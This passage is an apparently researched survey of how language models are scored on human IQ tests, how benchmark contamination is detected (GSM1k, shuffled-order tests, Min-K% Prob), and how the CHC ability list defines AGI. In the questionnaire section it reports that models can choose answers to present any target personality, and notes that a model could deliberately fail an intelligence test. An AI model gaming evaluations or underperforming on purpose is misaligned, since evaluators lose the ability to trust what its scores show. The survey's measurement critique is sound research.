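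Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also conclude that the positive correlation between abilities found in people does not hold in models once visual scores are included. Their table does not support this. A correlation depends on whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other, not on whether the average score is low. Among the six models with visual scores, verbal and visual scores correlate at about 0.5, largely because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in both. The correlation between working memory and visual scores is about zero, but most of the working memory scores were at or near the ceiling. Six models are too few to show whether the positive correlation holds.

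### Fourteen sections from 1996

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar unevenness in 18 models on a test with 14 sections. GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right and 53% of the numerical ones. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text and 103 on pictures.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that the test was self-scoring and first published in 1996. Test takers need the answers to score themselves, so the answers may well have been in the models' training data. But no model got more than 20% on the missing-numbers section, and every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping figure. Models that had memorised the answer key would have done better, so recall cannot explain much of the results in at least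 these two sections.

Small changes in the set-up changed the scores. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, precise and balanced modes, which were the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored an IQ of 132, and the balanced mode did worst. Abdelkarim and colleagues also had models criticise each other's answers before a second attempt. A large critic helped a small model, but a small critic made a large model worse, because the large model abandoned correct answers. Each score therefore describes a model under a particular set of instructions, unlike a person's Wechsler IQ, which is fairly stable from one month to the next.

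The choice of test matters even more. A visual IQ of 103 is average, but the best visual score in the Wechsler trial, which tested leading models from about the same time, was 81, and most were close to 50. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the models and norms were not identical, but they make it hard to assign a single visual IQ to a chatbot from 2024.

### What newer models have changed

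Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that incremental progress might not close the visual gap, and that models might need a separate architecture for vision. Their own results already included some evidence against this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 50th percentile on a visual subtest about balancing scales, while its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had scored near the bottom.

Two years later Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tried newer models on 428 new items modelled on the Wechsler subtests. They call this set the AIQ Benchmark, though it has nothing to do with the two earlier measures called AIQ. One subtest exists in two versions, with the same balance-scale problems in pictures and in words. A hard item runs as follows:

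- Three hearts balance one rectangle and one triangle.
- Two rectangles balance two squares and one heart.
- Three squares balance one heart and one triangle.
- What balances five rectangles?

The three equations determine only the ratios of the weights. If a triangle weighs 13, a heart weighs 8, a rectangle 11 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, and the only option with the same weight is two hearts and three triangles (16 + 39).

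| Accuracy in % | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scales in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balance scales in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points higher when the scales were described in words, so much of its difficulty must have come from the pictures rather than the algebra. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, no longer showed this difference. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues still describe the preference for language as architectural and call progress on visual organisation "largely stagnant". These claims are hard to reconcile with their newest scores, although the last two rows show that Gemini 3.1 Pro still makes many visual mistakes.

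These figures cannot be converted into IQs, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared the models only with one another. An accuracy of 80% might be well above or well below what people would get. The closest human comparison is in *VRIQ*, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored a little below people on abstract matrices. The visual scores of 50 from 2024 are clearly out of date, but nobody can tell from these items what a current model would score on the Wechsler test.

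### Mensa's matrices in words

Most of the IQ figures in circulation come from Tracking AI, a website run by Maxim Lott. In early 2024, Lott showed chatbots pictures of matrix puzzles. They all failed, but ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. To separate bad reasoning from bad vision, Lott then put the 35 questions in Mensa Norway's online test into words, describing each precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw it. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports the results of two runs per model. ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85, and Anthropic's Claude 3 was the first to score above 100.

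Mensa Norway does not give scores below 85. Lott noticed that each question was worth about 3 points near the bottom of the scale, and extended the scale downwards:

IQ = 85 + 3 × (right answers − 13)

A program that names letters at random gets one in six answers right on average, or 5.8, which is an IQ of 63.5 on this scale. The formula was meant only for low scores, but it fits the top of the scale quite well too. It gives 151 for 35 right answers, the test's ceiling.

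Describing a matrix in words takes some care, because the description can reveal the rule. Suppose an arrow points up in the first cell, right in the second and down in the third. Mentioning a quarter turn would give the model the rule. Listing only the three directions leaves the model to find it, but still reveals which features matter, as the text version of I-RAVEN does.

By 2025 Tracking AI was also using an unpublished test, with questions that had never been online. For both tests it reported the average of each model's seven latest runs. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives these scores from April 2025:

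| | Public test | Unpublished test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, questions in words | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro, questions in pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |

### What the gap means

Pairing a public test with an unpublished one is a good idea, because a model that has memorised the public answers should do worse on questions it cannot have seen. The 20-point gap between o3's scores looks like the result of such memorisation. Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, find a further sign of contamination in Tracking AI's data up to September 2025. Older models did relatively well on the public test, while most of the top scorers on the unpublished test were very recent.

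But several things can produce a gap:

gap = gain from having seen the public test + difference in difficulty + difference in how well the descriptions work + chance

In September 2024, every model that Lott tried did worse on the unpublished questions, according to the newsletter What's brewing in AI. Contamination could explain this, but the most obvious alternative is that those questions were harder. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes the unpublished test as designed to match Mensa's in difficulty, whereas CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls it harder. A harder test would also explain the pattern that Jaš and Gams noticed, because older models would fail it whether or not they had memorised Mensa's answers.

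Norms are supposed to solve this problem, since a given rank among people should mean the same on an easy test as on a hard one. That works only if the same people took both tests, or if equivalent samples each took one. CryptoSlate points out that Tracking AI has not explained how it converts scores to the IQ scale. If a group of people took both tests and averaged 10 points lower on the unpublished one, 10 points of o3's 20-point drop would be due to the difference between the tests and at most 10 to contamination.

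Comparing the gaps of two models would avoid the problem only if the unpublished test were harder by the same amount for every model. That amount would then cancel out, and o3 would have gained 11 points more than Llama 4 Maverick from having seen the public test. The results for o1 Pro count against this assumption. Its gap was 15 points when it received the questions in words and −11 when it received them as pictures. Having seen a test does not normally lower a score, so either the relative difficulty of the two tests depends on the format or chance plays a large part. GPT-4o's gap of 31 is also hard to interpret, because a score of 64 is about what guessing would give on the public test.

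Averaging seven runs of the same test evens out a model's inconsistency, but the score still depends partly on chance because of the choice of questions. If a model had a 30 in 35 chance of solving any question of this kind, its score on a 35-question test would typically vary by about two questions, or 6 IQ points, depending on which questions the test contained. Tracking AI published no margins of error with the scores.

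The public test has since become too easy to be informative. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in April 2026, or about one wrong answer in every three runs, and a report from September 2026 says a model reached the maximum score of 151. Jaš and Gams had projected a score of about 170 by that month, which is above the test's maximum. The ceiling also distorts the gap between public and unpublished test scores, because the gap must shrink as unpublished scores catch up, however much a model has memorised.

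The unpublished test is now the more useful of the two. The best score on it rose from about 70 in May 2024 to 125 in September 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reportedly scored 136 and 130. Memorising may have contributed to o3's 136 on the public test, but GPT-5.6 apparently matched that score 15 months later on questions that were not online. Exact overlap with the training data is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 60 points, but it is possible because Tracking AI has to send the questions to the developers' servers whenever it tests their models.

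Training on similar questions is a much more likely contributor to the scores, and keeping the test questions secret cannot rule it out. According to CryptoSlate, Tracking AI's researchers accept that models may have learned the format.

### Whether a machine can have an IQ

One objection to all these trials is that a test's items may not depend on the ability in a machine as they do in people. Sühr and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the ability itself, which psychologists defined by observing people, may not be a sensible way to describe a machine. They say that treating a chatbot's score as a measurement of a human trait is an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, likewise argues from trials of nine models, including GPT-5,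 that human cognitive frameworks and language models are incompatible.

The Wechsler results support the first worry. A program that scores higher than 99.9% of people on factual knowledge and lower than 98% of them on vocabulary does not fit the model behind the test, and a score of 89 summarizes its abilities poorly. The second worry is harder to assess because it is unclear what result would count against it.

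Sühr and colleagues also complain that many such studies can hardly fail. Researchers can say a chatbot has a human-like personality if its average answers on a questionnaire resemble people's, and a different personality if they don't. IQ trials are somewhat better, since their questions have right answers and chatbots have gotten many of them wrong. But researchers can still change the test after a chatbot fails it. When chatbots failed Mensa's picture questions, Lott described the pictures in words. That was a sensible way to find out what had gone wrong, but the later headlines about an IQ of 136 refer to this easier version of the test.

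Dropping human tests would not completely solve the problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions written for AI systems, and its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This process resembles the one Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had predicted, in which a committee picks items because machines fail them. The exam is demanding, but a low score partly reflects how the questions were chosen.

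### Ranking models and predicting performance

One reply to the objection is that a score can rank models and track their progress without measuring intelligence. Sühr and colleagues largely accept this. They cite research on image recognition in which models kept their order when researchers rebuilt a well-known test, even though their accuracy changed. Tracking AI's scores look similar. The four sets of results with questions in words have the same order on both tests, although the orders no longer match at the bottom if the picture version of o1 Pro is added. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 took the lead in September 2024 with 25 right answers out of 35, and kept it on the unpublished questions.

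Sühr and colleagues warn that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which competing chatbots are not. A developer that trains on thousands of matrices can raise its model's rank without improving anything else. As a remedy, they mention giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Rankings also become unreliable near the top of a scale. On the Wechsler verbal index, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 143 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 136.

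The more ambitious reply is that the scores predict how well models do at other things, as IQ does to some extent in people. The evidence for this is thin. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that models' scores on different tests are positively correlated, but this is only a relationship between tests. CryptoSlate notes that GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on tests of office work and computer use as well as on Mensa's matrices, which is consistent with the scores being predictive. But the best score on the unpublished test rose by about 55 points in 16 months, and chatbots improved at almost everything else over the same period, so a model's release date alone might have predicted its performance on office work just as well.

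There is some evidence on the other side, though not about intelligence tests. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave models human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality and checked whether the scores matched the models' behaviour in related tasks. Jung and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires do not transfer to models. A comparable study for IQ would rank models released within a few months of each other on unpublished matrices, then check whether the ranking holds for work that involves no puzzles.

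## Detecting test questions in training data: a rewritten school mathematics test

The gap Tracking AI reported between a public and an unpublished test is hard to interpret because nobody has shown that the two tests are equally difficult. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the same kind of comparison with school mathematics. They used far more questions and made a serious attempt to match the difficulty of the two tests. They wrote a new test, GSM1k, as a counterpart to GSM8K, a public set of 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

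School mathematics suits this experiment better than an intelligence test does. Each problem has one right answer, and writers can roughly control the difficulty through the number of steps. It is also practical to write more than a thousand new problems, which reduces the effect of chance on the results. For a model that gets about 85% of the questions right, chance alone could produce a gap of 17 percentage points between two tests as short as Mensa Norway's, but seldom more than 3 points between two tests of about 1,200 questions. Both kinds of test have questions and answers online, so a model may have trained on them.

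### Matching the difficulty

The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. A typical GSM8K problem begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week", and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year, which is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. In one of the new problems, someone buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a total profit of $24, so each share has to sell for 40 + 24/6 = $44.

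Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this step and a quality audit. The researchers dropped another 170 so that answer sizes matched those in GSM8K, since models have more trouble with large numbers. The remaining 1,205 problems cost about $180,000, or $150 each.

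They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people looked at groups of five problems, four old and one new, and earned a reward for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

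The first check is good evidence that the problems look alike, but the other two checks are weaker. Fourteen people solved about four problems each, which may be too few to reveal a moderate difference in difficulty. GPT-2, one of the two old models, got less than 1% of either set right, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference. If the new problems are slightly easier, as the people's results weakly suggest, the falls in the models' scores understate the effect of having seen GSM8K.

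### Which models did worse

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models. The table gives a selection.

| Accuracy in % | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
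| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

All six of Microsoft's Phi models did worse on the new problems, by 1 to 6 points, and so did every Mistral model except the largest. None of OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models or Google's Gemini models lost as much as a point, and several gained. Scores for Google's small Gemma models dropped more, in one case by 4 points.

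The pattern across model families is more reliable than any single gap. When the researchers used another common prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The largest of 60 gaps is also probably partly due to chance.

A model whose score falls this much may still be able to do mathematics. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved just over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters.

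Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The models' developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Mistral Large supports the second explanation, because its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If this is right, a steady score does not show that a model's training data were clean, because a model gains nothing from having seen a question it would have answered correctly anyway.

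### Whether memorised problems explain the fall

A model that has trained on a text usually finds it more predictable. For each model whose probabilities they could obtain, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how predictable it found the GSM8K test problems:

predictability = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier text)

Here xᵢ is a word or piece of a word, p is the probability the model gave it after reading the text before it, and c is the number of characters in the problem. The result is always negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text.

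Models that found the GSM8K problems more predictable tended to lose more on the new test. The rank correlation was 0.36, which would account for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks. (In places Zhang and colleagues give 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the relationship a good deal stronger.)

Math-Shepherd and Llemma are exceptions. Math-Shepherd scored 7 points lower on the new test, although it did not assign the GSM8K problems an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on the correct steps for GSM8K problems. Llemma did about as well on the new test as on the old one, although its developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, which is public.

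Recall of particular problems is therefore only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected practice material that resembles GSM8K, or trained several versions of a model and released the one that scored best on GSM8K. Either would raise the GSM8K score even if the training data contained no test problems.

GSM1k cannot measure the full effect of practice, because its writers imitated GSM8K. A model trained on 100,000 school word problems has an advantage on both tests, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. The drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k reflects exact overlap, paraphrase overlap and close tuning to GSM8K, but same-kind overlap could have raised both scores by any amount.

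### Searching the training data

Writing a second test is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to detect test questions directly. A developer who has the training data can search it for every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a question, and flag the question if enough of them turn up. The opening sentence about James has 12 words, so an exact copy contains five such runs, from "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different" to "letter to 2 different friends twice a week".

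Now suppose that a web page has this problem instead, followed by the answer, 624:

Every Monday and Friday, Ana sends each of her two cousins a letter three pages long. What is her page total after 52 weeks?

The calculation is the same, but the page shares no two consecutive words with the original, so no search for shared word sequences will find it. Training on such pages can raise a model's test scores a great deal. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three well-known tests, including GSM8K. Searching for shared word sequences also raises false alarms, for example when two different multiple-choice questions have the same answer options.

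A developer can search by meaning instead, by converting each text into a list of numbers and looking for texts with similar lists. But it is hard to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Spiesberger and colleagues, who found many reworded test problems in Olmo 3's filtered training data, recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small public model that judges whether two questions are really the same. They also want test writers to report how many duplicates such a model finds.

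### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but some models report how probable they find a given text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use these probabilities to look for copies of a whole test. Test questions normally circulate in a file with a fixed order. If that order was random to begin with, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. The test has four steps:

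1. Join the questions in their published order and record how probable the model finds the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and record the probability again, m times in all.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, and call this number k.
4. Calculate p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If 2 of 99 shuffled versions are more probable than the published order, p = 3/100 = 0.03. A model that had never seen the file would get a value this low only 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, and a lower limit requires more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster version. It divides the file into about 50 pieces and checks whether the published order is consistently more probable than the average of the shuffled orders across the pieces.

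To see how sensitive the test is, they trained a small model on ordinary text containing ten planted test sets. The faster version detected every set planted at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion. It missed all three sets planted once, and detection became reliable at around four copies.

They then tried the method on four public models and eight well-known tests. The clearest signal was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, which is borderline given about thirty comparisons. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B's p-value was 0.507, which shows no sign of contamination, even though Mistral's models as a family did worse on GSM1k. These results are compatible because the order test detects several word-for-word copies of the file in its original order, but misses paraphrases, single questions, reshuffled copies and practice on similar problems.

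The order test can also give false alarms when the published order is not random. If a reading test groups its questions by passage, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, because the order test flagged models that could not have trained on those questions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to several small models and multilingual tests and flagged every model but one. Some of those flags may be correct, but they are evidence of training on the test questions only if the published order was random.

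*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) describes Min-K% Prob, a method that tests one text at a time. It assumes that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probabilities, and that training on the text raises those probabilities. The method takes the probabilities of the least probable 20% of words and averages their logarithms. In a ten-word question that the model has not trained on, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.02, which gives an average of −4.3. If the model has trained on the question, they might be 0.2 and 0.3, which gives −1.4. A threshold of −3 would separate the two cases.

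In practice, the scores for texts a model has trained on overlap considerably with the scores for texts it hasn't. Given one text of each kind, the method gave the higher score to the one used in training 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. This figure may overstate the method's accuracy. The texts used in training were Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, and the others were about events in 2023, so the newer texts might have scored lower because of their new names and dates, whether or not the model had trained on the older ones.

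Shi and colleagues found that Min-K% Prob worked almost as well on reworded texts as on the originals. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports lower figures, with averages of 56% to 62% on original texts and 53% to 58% on reworded ones. It tested five models, only one of which Shi and colleagues had used. School mathematics problems are especially hard to detect because they are short and use everyday words. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen texts as training data when they are made up of common words. A refined version corrects for this, but it requires the model's probabilities for every possible next word, which closed models do not provide.

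Test writers can also prepare for detection by adding a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file of questions. Developers can then discard any page that contains the code, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete the code when given the first part. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a page with the code. But the marker protects only files that keep it, and someone who copies one question into a forum or rewords it for a blog will normally leave it out.

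### Psychological questionnaires

Personality questionnaires are closer to intelligence tests than school mathematics is, and psychologists often print them in full. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values, morality and traits such as narcissism. They conclude that models have memorised many of the items, know the scoring rules, and can choose their answers to get a particular score.

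| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity, up to 1) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in the key word of an item | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Name the trait that an item measures (accuracy score, up to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
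| Pick the answer that earns a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

The evidence for memorised items is much stronger for GPT-5 than for the average model. When asked for an item by number, the average model's answer was no closer to the real wording than a general description of the trait would be. GPT-5's answers were clearly closer, and it also filled in most of the missing key words.

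The other three tasks need little or no memory of the questionnaire. Anyone who reads the statement "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can tell that it concerns extraversion and that agreeing with it should lower the score. The prompt for the last task even supplied the item, the trait, the possible answers and the target score.

The last result is still a problem for personality tests given to models, because a model that can identify what a question measures can present any personality. An intelligence test is less vulnerable because, although a model could deliberately fail it, the model can't get a high score without finding the right answers.

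### An audit of MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar reported three experiments on MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They found that 13.8% of the sampled questions were contaminated.

To get this figure, they took nine questions from each of the 57 subjects and searched the web for the beginning of each. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both more than 30% of its eight-word runs and the correct answer. The figure therefore measures how many questions anyone can find online with their answers, not whether any of the six models trained on them, and it misses reworded copies. The figures for single subjects mean very little, since the 67% for philosophy is six questions out of nine.

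Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying the reported accuracy (0.74) by the share of flagged questions (0.138) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. The estimate would be the same if the models had never seen any of the questions.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions, and the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. It fell to 54.5% when GPT-4o also replaced key names with indirect descriptions. This is a sensible test, but a reworded question can be harder or less clear than the original, and nobody tested the new versions on people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9 points on the questions it had reworded. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the larger fall, 7.0 points when averaged over models and 11.5 when averaged over subjects.

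In the third experiment, which produced the most alarming figure, Reddy and Karmakar hid one word of each question, or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. They counted a question as memorised if a model found the exact word or at least half the words of the wrong answer. On average, the models did this for 72.5% of questions. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with picking words at random, which would almost never succeed. But language models are trained to predict words from their context, so a model could restore "blood" in a question about what the heart pumps without having seen the question before. A fairer comparison would use new questions of the same kind, as GSM1k does.

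DeepSeek-R1's results are odd enough to suggest a scoring fault. It got 29% of the original questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and never restored a hidden word exactly, while the other models restored at least half. Reddy and Karmakar infer that it had stored the questions in a "compressed conceptual form", but a simpler explanation is that the scoring program could not read its long answers.

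### New, dated and altered questions

Since detection is unreliable, many test writers try to prevent overlap instead. Their main remedies remove different kinds of it:

| Remedy | Exact overlap | Paraphrase overlap | Same-kind overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Removed until they leak | Removed if the questions are really new | Remains |
| Questions written after a model's training | Removed for that model | Removed if the questions are really new | Remains |
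| Old questions with new numbers | Recalled answers no longer work | Recalled methods still work | Remains |

Secrecy is the most direct remedy, but it is hard to maintain. Like Tracking AI, Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the companies that run closed models. They assumed companies do not normally train on such data, and kept back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the questions. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

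Questions with a known writing date can be public from the start. If a model's training data end in March and someone writes a question in April, the model can't have trained on it. Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about recent events for the same reason. The protection lasts only until the next model, so writers have to keep producing new questions. It also depends on developers correctly reporting when the training data end, and on the question being new in substance, since a competition problem from this year may be a reworded one from 1985.

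Templates are much cheaper than paying people to write new problems. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test based on GSM8K, turns published problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. In a new version of one problem, James might write a 4-page letter to 3 friends twice a week, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 52 = 1,248 pages a year. A model that has memorised the original answer, 624, now gets the problem wrong. But a model that has memorised the worked solution only has to put in the new numbers, so it still benefits from having seen the original. Zhang and colleagues say that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems, which is why they paid people to write new ones.

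### Easy questions asked repeatedly

By late 2026 the best models were far beyond school mathematics. In November, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

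The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of questions counted only if the model got every variation right on repeated runs, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which included smaller and faster ones, scored 18.6%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

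Some of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, even if it had never memorised anything. The stricter score is useful for measuring reliability, but the gap between the two scores doesn't measure contamination.

The variations make memorising less useful, because a model that has learned the answer to one version will often get another wrong. Kelly and colleagues also wrote new originals and published only about a fifth of the prompts, which protects the rest from exact and paraphrase overlap until they leak. Repeating a prompt rules out lucky answers but does not remove overlap, because a model can give a memorised answer every time.

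The percentages are harder to interpret because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. As with *Humanity's Last Exam*, the scores therefore partly reflect a search for questions that models fail, so they are not the scores that models would get on easy questions in general.

Here too, the training data can contain the same kind of question as the test, since a developer can generate any number of pictures of mugs and train a model to count them. The model would then count more reliably, but its score would be weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar tasks.

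Spiesberger and colleagues suggest detecting such narrow preparation by reporting scores on a second test from the same field beside the main one. If scores rise on the main test but not on the second, the model has probably learned more about the test than about the field. The model must already score well above chance on the second test, a condition their own detective puzzles did not meet. Another approach is to give every question its own rule, as the designers of the ARC puzzles tried to do, so that practice on one question helps less with the next.

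## Scoring models on the human list of cognitive abilities

A developer can prepare a model for one test more easily than for tests of every kind of mental ability. Some researchers have therefore tried to score models on most of the list of abilities that psychologists use for people.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The standard list of human cognitive abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. The psychologist Kevin McGrew built it by merging Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory of fluid and crystallised ability with John Carroll's survey of a century of research on mental tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the three levels of the CHC model. The general factor is at the top. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing, smell and touch. The bottom level has more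 than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction.

Psychologists arrived at this list through correlations. People who are good at finding the rule in a matrix also tend to be good at continuing number series, more so than their general ability alone would predict, so psychologists group both tasks under fluid reasoning. This model of human abilities has critics, but publishers have followed it when revising almost all major clinical intelligence tests.

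### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including McGrew, uses the list to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people otherwise use loosely for AI about as capable as a human. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out smell, touch and movement, divides long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and gives each of the resulting ten abilities 10 points.

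| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
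| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points for each ability are divided differently. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got both points for deduction, two of the four for induction, both for working out what other people believe, and the one point for planning. It got no points for adaptation, which includes a card-sorting task in which the test taker has to discover the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

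Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples, but they don't set fixed questions. Evaluators use the best tests available and judge the results themselves. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the exact items, but two evaluators may give the same model different scores. To guard against contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar ones, which would not remove the overlap with training questions of the same kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the scheme measures how many areas a system covers and does not require it to transfer its skills to new conditions.

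GPT-4's zero for reasoning can't mean that it failed every reasoning problem, since it solved 81% of the digit matrices in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment. The published scores are all whole points, so an evaluator may give no points for partial success.

The zero for memory storage depends on what counts as part of the model. People get around the lack of lasting memory by putting earlier material back into the model's input, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Excluding the workarounds is a reasonable way to find out what a model lacks, but a product that keeps notes between conversations may be more useful than the model's zero suggests.

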